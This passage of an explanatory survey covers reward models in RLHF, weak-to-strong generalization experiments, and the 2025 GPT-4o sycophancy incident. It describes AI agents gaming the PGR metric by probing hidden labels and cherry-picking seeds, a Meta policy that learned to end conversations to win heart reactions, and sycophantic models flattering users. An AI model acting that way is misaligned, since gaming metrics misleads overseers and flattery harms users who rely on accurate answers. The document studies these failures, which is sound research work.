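Dou and colleagues separated the effects of the reference answers and the special pretraining in tests with an 8B policy that started at 56.5. A conventional 1.8B reward model raised it to 57.6. Adding the reference answers brought it to 59.5, and adding the special pretraining as well brought it to 62.6. The small reward model needed both to beat the 72B reward model, which reached 60.5. Its task was easier than a conventional reward model's because it had to recognize how close an answer came to a good one, without working out what a good answer would be. This method needs someone to write good answers, which is a problem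 when the policy is more capable than anyone available to write them.

The 1.8B and 7B reward models predicted human preferences about equally well, but training with the 7B model gave clearly better results. With Llama 3.1 8B as the policy, the average was 52.7 after training with the smaller reward model and 56.3 with the larger.

Some evidence also suggests that judges below a certain size are useless and that above another size they hardly improve. In *RANGER*, Mikhaylov, Konoplev and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to search a database of linked facts, with a language model judging whether the facts it found supported an answer. The program trained with an 8B judge did worse than a conventional search method that needed no training. Training with a 24B judge gave much better results, and a 128B judge added little. The 8B judge was the most generous of the three, which may have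 made it easier to exploit. The test had only 150 questions and the judges had received no special training, so these thresholds probably do not apply elsewhere.

### What large judges cost and which sizes developers disclose

A reward model runs only while the policy is being trained, so even a large one adds no compute after release. Pan points out that this changes if developers also use the reward model to choose among the released model's answers, because it then has to run every day. Reasoning judges need a lot of compute even during training. Liu and colleagues needed as many machines to run theirs as to train the policy.

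NVIDIA's published figures suggest that some developers now accept these costs. The reward models for Nemotron-Cascade and Nemotron 3 Super, unlike InstructGPT's, were larger than the policies they trained. But two model families from one company, which sells the chips used for such training, are weak evidence of what other developers do.

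## Weak-to-strong experiments: whether a strong model can surpass a weak supervisor

InstructGPT's labelers understood most of their tasks, but RLHF becomes much harder when a model is better at a task than the people who judge its work. If a model wrote a million lines of complicated code, for example, people could not reliably tell whether the program followed their instructions or was safe to run.

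In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) looked for a way to study this problem before such systems exist. They used a small language model in place of the human judges and a large one in place of the more capable system. The large model might learn to reproduce the small model's judgments, including its mistakes. If it instead performs better than the small model that trained it, researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization.

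### A small model as the supervisor

The researchers used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family. The largest had about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. For each task, they first fine-tuned a small model, the weak supervisor, on examples with true labels. The weak supervisor then labeled new examples, and the researchers fine-tuned a large model, the strong student, on those labels alone. For comparison, they fine-tuned a copy of the large model on true labels. Its performance is the ceiling, an estimate of how well the large model can do the task when label errors don't limit it.

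In these experiments, the strong student learns to predict the weak supervisor's labels on a fixed set of examples. In RLHF, by contrast, the policy is rewarded whenever it finds an answer that the weaker reward model overrates. The student gains nothing by finding the supervisor's errors, and the main danger is that it copies them. With unlimited data, a student that fitted the labels perfectly would make exactly the supervisor's mistakes.

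To measure success, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80%, and the student is right 62% of the time. The student has closed 2 points of the 20-point gap, so its PGR is 10%. If the student were right 70% of the time, its PGR would be 50%. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of zero, and one that does worse has a negative PGR.

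Performance gap recovered (PGR) is a relative measure, so a high PGR doesn't mean a model is accurate. If the supervisor's accuracy is 52% and the ceiling is 60%, a student with 59.2% accuracy has a PGR of 90% but is still wrong about two times in five.

### Language tasks, chess and reward modeling

Burns and colleagues tried three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 language benchmarks, covering subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, which they converted into yes-or-no questions. Students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was far smaller. Larger students tended to recover more, and the largest often recovered over 50%.

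In the chess task, the models had to find the best move in a puzzle. When the supervisor was only slightly smaller than the student, PGR could exceed 40%, but with the smallest supervisors it was close to zero. Larger students recovered less of the gap, the opposite of the trend in the language tasks. Some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without training on puzzles.

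The third task, reward modeling, used the comparisons that OpenAI had used to train reward models for ChatGPT. The student had to predict which of two answers a person preferred. It usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when it was fairly close in size to its supervisor.

When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy in reward modeling often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. This resembles overoptimization, although the student was trained to match labels, not to maximize a score. Stopping training at the best point would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points, but the researchers could find that point only by checking against the true labels.

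### Why the reward-modeling result matters most for RLHF

The reward-modeling task corresponds to the step of RLHF that creates the trainer model. The PGR of about 10% on this task suggests that size alone does little to help a reward model overcome mistakes in its labels and guide the policy better than its labelers could. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF in its ordinary form will probably scale poorly to models more capable than people.

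The weak-to-strong experiments measured only how accurately the students predicted preferences and did not use any of them to train a policy. They left open whether the students' scores would remain accurate once a policy was trained to maximize them, so even a reward model with a high performance gap recovered (PGR) might train a policy poorly.

A further limitation is that the "true labels" in this task are people's choices. A student that recovered the whole gap would predict human preferences as well as a large model can. That would not show that it can correct human mistakes, because the experiment uses human choices as the standard and a small model as the flawed judge.

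### The confidence loss

The best remedy for the language tasks rewards the student for trusting itself. Burns and colleagues added a term to the training loss that reinforces the student's own confident predictions, even where they contradict the supervisor. The student then learns to match a mixture of the two opinions:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own answer

The student's own answer is rounded to 0 or 1. The weight α starts at zero, so the student begins by learning from the supervisor. The weight then rises over the first fifth of training, reaching 0.75 for the largest students.

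Suppose the supervisor gives a 40% chance that a statement is true, and the student gives 90%. Ordinary training would pull the student toward 0.40, which amounts to judging the statement false. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85, so the student still judges the statement true.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. The rounding rule also depends on knowing roughly how often each answer should occur, which is easy for balanced yes-or-no questions but hard for most of what people ask a language model.

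The method can fail when the student is confidently wrong, because the student then reinforces its own error. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) tested the method on open models, with GPT-2 as the supervisor and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the student. The table gives the PGR for SciQ (science questions), BoolQ (reading comprehension) and CosmosQA (common sense about everyday situations).

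| Training method | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels only | 46% | 4% | 21% |
| Confidence loss | 61% | −11% | 27% |
| Selective method | 65% | 15% | 35% |

On BoolQ, the confidence loss made the student worse than its supervisor. With a better supervisor, a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the loss helped on BoolQ too, raising PGR from 18% to 33%.

Lang and colleagues' selective method first tries to establish whether the student's confidence is justified. They train the student on separate questions with known answers to predict whether it will get a question right. When the predicted chance is above 80%, the student learns from its own answer. Otherwise, it learns from the supervisor's label, adjusted slightly toward the labels of similar questions. The method did best on all three benchmarks, but most of the gap remained on two of them. It also depends on the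 student's ability to predict when it is right carrying over from questions people can check to questions they can't.

### Other remedies and their gains

Burns and colleagues improved results on chess puzzles by bootstrapping. Instead of having the smallest model train the largest directly, they had it train a slightly larger one, which labeled new puzzles for the next, using two intermediate models. The gap between supervisor and student was then small enough at each step for the student to improve on its supervisor, and accuracy kept rising with the student's size instead of leveling off. The same procedure brought only small gains on the language tasks and none in reward modeling, where ordinary training had not become less effective as the gap widened.

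For reward modeling, the researchers first trained the student to continue the conversations in the comparison data, ignoring which answers people had preferred, so that it would be more familiar with the material before it saw any weak labels. This raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points. PGR reached between 30% and 40% when they also stopped training at the best moment, which requires true labels to identify. Part of the gain may come from the answers, since some were written by people or by models stronger than the supervisor.

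Many simpler ideas failed. Stronger weight decay, dropout and smaller updates, which are common ways to keep a model from fitting its training data too closely, did not significantly improve results. Training only on the labels in which the supervisor was most confident helped when the labels were around 60% accurate, but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70% to 80%. No method worked in every setting, and Burns and colleagues present their methods as evidence that progress is possible, not as something developers should use.

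### What the strong model already knows

The hopeful argument is that the supervisor doesn't have to teach the student the task. A model that can write complicated code probably already represents internally whether that code does what the user asked. The supervisor then only needs to indicate which of the many things the student could report it should report, and flawed labels may be good enough for that.

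Some of the results fit this argument well. Larger students repeated their supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller students did, although a larger model should be able to fit any set of labels more easily. Training on weak labels also made the right answers easier to read from the student's internal state. On a subset of the language tasks, linear classifiers trained with true labels on the student's internal state reached 72% accuracy before the student was trained on weak labels and 78% afterward. Fine-tuning the whole model on true labels gave 82%.

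In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the knowledge comes from pretraining. They used 154 saved copies of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, two open language models, from successive points in their pretraining. A 1-billion-parameter model supervised each copy in a reward-modeling task. The earliest copies, about the first 15 for Pythia, could not surpass the supervisor. Later copies did, and after further pretraining their accuracy leveled off and fluctuated.

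The students did best when a linear classifier could identify the preferred answer from their internal state before any training on weak labels. In one comparison, how well the classifier could do this explained about 90% of the variation in their results. But the students were themselves linear classifiers attached to a frozen model, so both measurements draw on the same information. That makes the link less surprising, and a weaker finding than the dependence on pretraining.

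Yao and colleagues also give a mathematical account of why the starting point matters. In their simplified model, the task is to find one correct direction among d dimensions. A random start is almost perpendicular to that direction, with a correlation of around 1/√d, or 0.01 for 10,000 dimensions. For the difficult tasks they consider, training from such a start fails even with true labels. Pretraining can place the student near enough for training to work. The weak labels then pull it toward the correct direction as long as its distance from it is greater than

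φ / μ

where φ is an upper limit on how far the supervisor's bias distorts each update, and μ measures how strongly the task itself pulls the student toward the truth. With φ at 0.1 and μ at 0.5, the pull is dependable until the student is within 0.2 of the right answer. The student surpasses its supervisor if it gets closer than the supervisor is, and then stalls, because nothing in the labels distinguishes the remaining error from the truth.

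Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a small neural network that learns a reward. Pretraining has roughly narrowed the search for the relevant feature to a small subspace of s dimensions, but hasn't identified the feature itself. They prove that weak labels let the network find it with a number of examples that grows as s^(3/2) and doesn't depend on the full dimension d. For s = 100 and d = 10,000, this is on the order of 1,000 examples, compared with at least about 10,000 for a model without this pretraining, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The network also keeps the features it needs for other tasks, which ordinary fine-tuning can erase. However, their guarantee never puts the student's error below the supervisor's, so it explains how weak labels can bring out existing knowledge with few examples, but not why the student would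 become better at the task than its supervisor.

Theorists have proposed several conditions under which the student surpasses its supervisor. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the usual ones: the student can represent more than the supervisor, its training constrains it more strongly or differently, or training stops before it has learned the supervisor's errors. The OpenAI experiments fit the last explanation best, since accuracy often rose and then fell, while most of the added constraints made no difference. Greater capacity must also play some part, because without it the student could do no better than the supervisor.

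### Errors that are easy to imitate

Burns and colleagues name two ways their experiments may be too optimistic. First, human knowledge may have leaked into the students. The pretraining data contain a great deal of human work, including text much like the benchmark questions, so the students had seen people more capable than the supervisor do the task well. A superhuman system would have no such examples of superhuman work, and its knowledge might be harder to bring out.

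One of their side experiments reduces this worry a little. They used AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to supervise a newer vision model that had learned from unlabeled images and so hadn't been taught the categories beforehand. The student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of about 42%.

The other concern is that imitating supervisors will be easier for future models than it was for the students in the experiments. Language models become very good at predicting what people will say by training on an enormous amount of human writing. If people label a model's training examples, predicting their judgments and mistakes may be easier for it than working out what they would have said with better understanding. The students in the experiments had no comparable practice at predicting the small language models that supervised them.

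The student models still copied some of their supervisors' errors, since they agreed with the supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, both must give the same wrong answer in at least 10% of cases, or a third of the supervisor's mistakes.

To test how much the kind of error matters, the researchers made artificial labels with the same accuracy but different mistakes. Students did much better than the labels when the mistakes were random, because they could not predict the mistakes and learned only the underlying pattern. When the mistakes followed a rule that was easy to represent, students learned the rule and did only slightly better than the labels.

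In the most extreme test, the researchers added a sentence to every question that gave the supervisor's opinion and asked for the student's, so the student could imitate the supervisor by copying the stated opinion. The average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. The setting is artificial, but it shows that the good results on language tasks depended on the supervisor's errors being hard to predict. Human errors often follow patterns, such as preferring a confident answer or a long one, and a model trained on a large part of the internet is well placed to learn them.

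People could avoid some of these errors by labeling only the cases they understand and hoping that the model generalizes to harder ones. The chess experiments give limited support for this. Models fine-tuned on easy puzzles with correct answers improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did about as well as with no fine-tuning, or slightly worse. On the language tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well.

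### Reward models on unfamiliar preference data

Burns and colleagues tested their students on data of the same kind as the training data, but a deployed reward model scores many other kinds of conversation. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that weak labels that are confidently wrong can be especially harmful when the data change. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, measured how well weakly supervised reward models perform under such a change.

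The researchers used supervisors with 1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, from the Llama and Qwen families, and students with 8 billion. Three of their datasets contain comparisons about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained each student on one dataset, the source, and tested it on the other two of the same type without further training. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the Llama models judged correctly when HelpSteer3 was the source.

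| Model and training labels | HelpSteer3 (source) | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B supervisor | 74.0 | 53.0 | 63.9 |
| 8B student, weak labels | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
| 8B student, weak labels with ANCHOR | 77.6 | 61.2 | 71.8 |
| 8B model, true HelpSteer3 labels | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| 8B model, true labels from the dataset in each column | 79.3 | 72.6 | 77.3 |

On Anthropic Helpful, the ordinary student was right 54.4% of the time, little better than chance. All three datasets are supposed to measure helpfulness, but they differ in conversation length, the source of the answers, and how people or models chose between them.

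Le and colleagues conclude that a student's gains over its supervisor on the source data often fail to transfer to new data. The size of the gain on the source data poorly predicted the gain elsewhere. One Llama student beat its supervisor by 3.1 points on Anthropic Harmless, its source dataset, but only matched it on RAIL, another harmlessness dataset. Students trained with the confidence loss fell below their supervisors in 5 of 24 tests on unfamiliar data. With ordinary training, however, the student matched or beat its supervisor in 23 of the 24 tests, and its average lead was 2.4 points, compared with 1.2 points on the source data. Both models usually did worse on new data, but the student usually stayed ahead.

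Weak labels also cause little of the loss, most of which would remain even if people labeled the source data perfectly. On unfamiliar data, the ordinary students were on average 6.4 points less accurate than 8-billion-parameter models trained on true labels from that data. Models trained on true labels from the source were already 5.2 points behind, so the weak labels account for only about 1.2 points.

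The researchers' remedy, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained student and adds a penalty that grows as the student's internal state moves away from the copy's. The penalty resembles the KL penalty in RLHF, but it restrains the model's internal state instead of its answers. It is meant to stop the student from replacing general knowledge about good answers with features that matter only in the source data.

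ANCHOR cut the loss due to weak labels from about 1.2 points to 0.2. The total loss on unfamiliar data fell only from 6.4 to 5.5 points, because the rest comes from the difference between datasets. In one case, a Qwen student with HelpSteer3 as its source was still 2.6 points worse than its supervisor on Anthropic Helpful. Le and colleagues also used some of the reward models to pick the best of four answers, and ANCHOR improved the choice by about 2 percentage points on average over ordinary training. They did not use any of the reward models for reinforcement learning.

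### A PGR of 1,537.5%

One of the results also shows how PGR can break down. A Qwen student that trained on PKU-SafeRLHF with the confidence loss achieved a PGR of 1,537.5%. Its supervisor was right 87.97% of the time, the ceiling was 88.05%, and the student reached 89.20%:

(89.20 − 87.97) / (88.05 − 87.97) = 1.23 / 0.08 = 15.375

The test set has 1,222 comparisons, so the 0.08-point gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is about one comparison, and the student's 1.23-point gain is about 15. Dividing the gain by such a small gap produced a very large number, but the gap is well within the variation between training runs. On Anthropic Harmless, the same student was 0.39 points less accurate than its supervisor.

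A student trained on weak labels exceeded the ceiling in this case, so it was not a true upper limit. PGR is informative only if true labels give the large model a clear advantage. When the gap is small, the plain accuracies are more useful. Le and colleagues report them alongside several measures based on simple differences.

### Transferring what a small model learned

A weak trainer can also supply scores instead of labels, which is closer to RLHF. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) started with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. Reinforcement learning had raised its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 28.5% to 51.3%. They wanted to use the smaller model to train a 7-billion-parameter model that already scored 56.7%.

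When the larger model learned to imitate the smaller one, its accuracy fell to about 50%, roughly the smaller model's level. The researchers then rewarded the larger model only for what reinforcement learning had changed in the smaller one. The reward for each token is

log(probability after reinforcement learning / probability before)

Suppose reinforcement learning raised the small model's probability for one step in a solution from 2% to 8% and lowered its probability for another from 60% to 50%. The first step gets a reward of ln 4, or about 1.39, and the second gets about −0.18. The new reward favors the first step because it rewards the changes that made the small model better. Imitating the small model would favor the second step, which still has a much higher probability.

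This raised the larger model's accuracy to 63.1%. A different model with 4 billion parameters, which started even further above its trainer, went from 72.5% to 77.6%. Direct preference optimization is based on the same reward formula.

The result is good evidence that a trainer can improve a larger model that is better at the task, provided the larger model does not copy the trainer's overall behavior. It is much weaker evidence about human supervision, because the small model learned from math problems with checkable answers. Feng and colleagues transferred a reliable signal through a weak model, whereas the labels in the OpenAI experiments were unreliable to begin with.

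### AI agents that search for better methods

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes how Anthropic used AI agents to search for better methods. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each able to write code and run experiments independently, worked in parallel and shared their findings. They had to train a 4-billion-parameter student on labels from a half-billion-parameter supervisor. The student's main task was to predict which of two chat answers people had preferred. OpenAI's students had recovered about 10% of the gap on essentially the same task.

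Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and the best method reached a PGR of 23%. The agents reached 97% within five days, working about 800 hours in total at a cost of roughly $18,000.

Most of their methods use the student's own knowledge to decide which weak labels to trust. One, with a PGR of 78%, prompts the untrained student for its preference several times, using different wording and both orders of the answers. It then estimates how likely each weak label is to be correct, given the supervisor's confidence and the student's preferences, and trains on the corrected labels. Another, with a PGR of 93%, searches the student's internal state for a direction that behaves like a judgment of which answer is better. It gives more weight to examples where this judgment matches the weak label, and then rewards the student for choosing the same answer when the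 order is reversed.

The 97% probably overstates the progress. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR, so they were partly fitting the test. They also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. Some worked out hidden labels by changing a single prediction and checking whether the PGR went up. Others trained with many random starting values and kept whichever result happened to score highest. On programming problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, which required neither the supervisor nor the student. The agents exploited PGR, itself a proxy, much as a policy exploits a reward model.

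Wen and colleagues tested two of the methods on mathematics and programming data that the agents had not used in their search. The best method worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on programming, where the student's predictions before training were much less accurate.

Wen and colleagues also tried the label-correction method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, with a dataset about helpfulness in chat. It improved the result by half a point, which could be due to chance. The base model's preferences between answers were too weak to correct the labels. They had asked the base model only for an immediate choice of A or B, and they suspect it would have used more of what it knew if it had reasoned first.

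## GPT-4o in April 2025: an update that flattered its users

The students in the weak-to-strong experiments copied their supervisors' errors when those errors followed a pattern that was easy to learn. People who rate a chatbot's answers can make such errors, because many slightly prefer answers that agree with them. A model that learns from these ratings may become sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear even when it is inaccurate or bad for them. In April 2025 this happened to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week.

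OpenAI began releasing an updated GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained about its absurd flattery. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe". ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday, the company began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

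OpenAI published two accounts of the incident. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 29, 2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) gives more detail about the training and the decision to release the update.

### A new reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behavior. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

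A user who gives a thumbs-up sees only one answer, whereas InstructGPT's labelers compared answers. The user also wrote the question, may have a personal stake in the answer, and may find out only months later that the advice was bad. OpenAI considers this feedback useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but acknowledges that it can favor agreeable answers.

OpenAI did not disclose how much weight it gave the new signal or the size of any model that computed it. The incident is therefore evidence about what human feedback rewards, but it provides little evidence about whether a trainer model is too small.

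### Why the release tests missed it

Offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

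Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The newspaper's sources, however, say the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI released the model anyway because of the positive user results, a decision it later called wrong. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, although its own guidelines discouraged the behavior and its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

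The A/B test was also a poor check on this change. OpenAI's A/B tests measure, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had trained the model to improve. In Gao and colleagues' terms, this amounts to using the proxy reward as part of the gold reward. A model that earned more approval through flattery would look better in both training and the test.

### What OpenAI knew and what it suspected

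OpenAI established that the model was sycophantic, that the update included a new reward signal, and that the company had lacked a suitable test. It was less certain of the cause. Its early assessment was that each of the changes "may have played a part". It believed that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

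Retraining the model without the new signal would show whether the flattery disappeared, but OpenAI published no such experiment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more definitely that OpenAI's teams traced the flattery to giving too much weight to conversations users had liked, but their report gives no measurements either.

The version that OpenAI restored, known as GG and dating from late March, may have had the same problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. If OpenAI first added the thumbs signal in April, something else must have contributed to the sycophancy in March. But OpenAI described thumbs data in its first account as a regular part of how it teaches its models, so it may have trained GG on the same feedback in another form.

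### Meta's experiment with user reactions

Meta has published a much more detailed experiment of this kind. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on a million examples to predict which answers from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart emoji, or Love reaction, from users. They then used this model, alongside separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, to train a 70-billion-parameter policy.

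The researchers trained three versions that differed only in the weight of the Love score and tested them on real users. The helpfulness figures come from the helpfulness reward model.

| Weight of Love score | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to receive one. The policies learned to end conversations. Both asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the one with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye after every message.

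Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated strongly (0.95) with the rate of Love reactions, but Han and colleagues found the model poor at telling factual answers from false ones. A larger reward model might have predicted Love reactions still better without improving on this, because a Love reaction doesn't show whether an answer is true. The reactions were also rare. About 0.1% of answers received one, so a 28% increase means roughly 128 per 100,000 answers instead of 100.

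### How a slight preference becomes a strong tendency

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes the mechanism mathematically. It begins when labelers compare an answer that endorses a user's false belief with one that corrects it, and choose the endorsement slightly too often. The reward model then scores endorsement slightly higher. Labelers may favor agreement whatever the user believes, so the reward model can learn to reward agreement in general, even from data that cover both sides of an issue. Reinforcement learning then makes agreeing answers more likely wherever they score higher.

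Suppose labelers choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Suppose also that the reference model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time and otherwise corrects it. The best policy's odds of agreement are then the reference model's odds multiplied by e^(0.20/β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty.

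| β | Share of answers that agree after training |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% |
| 0.2 | 41% |
| 0.1 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 93% |

With a weak penalty, a 55 to 45 preference for agreement becomes a policy that agrees almost every time. The increase also depends on how often the reference model agreed before training. If it agreed only once in 1,000 answers, training with β at 0.1 would raise this to about 7 in 1,000. A model that reliably corrects a mistake before reinforcement learning is therefore much harder to make sycophantic.

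The same arithmetic shows how a new reward signal could weaken an old one, as OpenAI suspected had happened. Suppose the main signal scores the correction 0.3 higher, while user feedback scores agreement 0.5 higher. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the combined reward favors the correction by 0.22, and with β at 0.1 the policy agrees 3% of the time. If the two signals have equal weight, it favors agreement by 0.10, and the policy agrees 40% of the time. In this illustrative example, a moderate change in weights reverses the direction of training.

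A majority for agreement isn't always enough to cause the problem. If there are ten possible corrections, nine dull and one excellent, raters might prefer the agreeing answer to each dull one 60% of the time, but to the excellent one only 1% of the time. The agreeing answer would then win 54% of comparisons overall, yet its reward would be about 0.1 below the corrections' average because the excellent one scores so much higher. Shapira and colleagues prove that this average gap determines whether light training makes agreement more or less common, provided the reward model fits the preferences exactly. Under heavier training, a few answers with extreme scores can matter more than the average.

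They also tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score. Best-of-n selection made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts. The language model was explicitly told to agree or correct, so the percentage may differ for answers written without such instructions.

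### The 2023 evidence on human preferences

Researchers had documented the problem well before OpenAI's update. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Accuracy fell by as much as 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

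To test whether human feedback encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected which answer people preferred. It predicted people's preferences in new pairs with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

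Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer people preferred, although people also favored truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, so the 55% in the worked example is realistic for such a bias.

Optimizing against Claude 2's reward model, which Anthropic had trained on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness, had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-n selection with the reward model made assistants less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 more often repeated users' mistakes and gave biased feedback on work they liked. It was already somewhat sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

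Sharma and colleagues also wrote prompts based on 266 common misconceptions. The reward model scored a convincing endorsement of the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. This figure overstates the bias, because the endorsement was the best of 4,096 attempts and the correction included no explanation. When the correction explained the mistake, the reward model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time.

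### A 2026 re-examination

Agreeing with users is often right, since much of what they say is true. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model judge whether an answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They applied this to three collections of human preferences: Chatbot Arena, which contains votes from people using chatbots; HH-RLHF, the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues had studied; and Community Alignment, which contains choices by annotators in five countries.

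| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was modest and often strongest when the user was right. For false claims about moral or personal matters, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but was slightly below it in Community Alignment.

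Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple story that people generally prefer flattery and models learn it from them. This is a useful correction, but the more agreeable answer still won about 59% of comparisons in the first two datasets, leaving out ties, and training can amplify even a modest preference. If raters favor agreement when it is justified, a reward model might also learn to favor agreement in general. The researchers did not train any models on these data, so they could not measure either effect.

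The large gap in Chatbot Arena fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that feedback is more biased when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. ChatGPT users who give a thumbs-up are also judging answers to their own prompts. But the datasets differ in many other ways, and nobody has yet isolated the effect of this difference.

The bias can remain when an AI judge replaces people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading rules for values such as empathy and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided correcting users' factual errors. After 1,000 steps of training, policies trained to emphasize 20 such values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for policies trained to do the opposite. The effect is small, and the researchers had picked the values most likely to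 produce it. With randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions.

### Effects on users

The update was available for only a few days, and nobody has measured what harm it did. The evidence on sycophantic chatbots covers a longer period. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. ChatGPT had told one man that he lived in a simulated reality and another that his mathematical formula would break the internet. Such cases make it clear that sycophancy can be worse than annoying, but they can't show how often ChatGPT caused or worsened a crisis.

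OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. People who were already lonely or distressed may have used it more, so the finding doesn't show that heavy use caused those outcomes. Researchers studied sycophancy more directly in 2026. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a study in *Science* in which Cheng and colleagues concluded that sycophantic AI makes people less inclined to act for others' benefit and more dependent on the AI.

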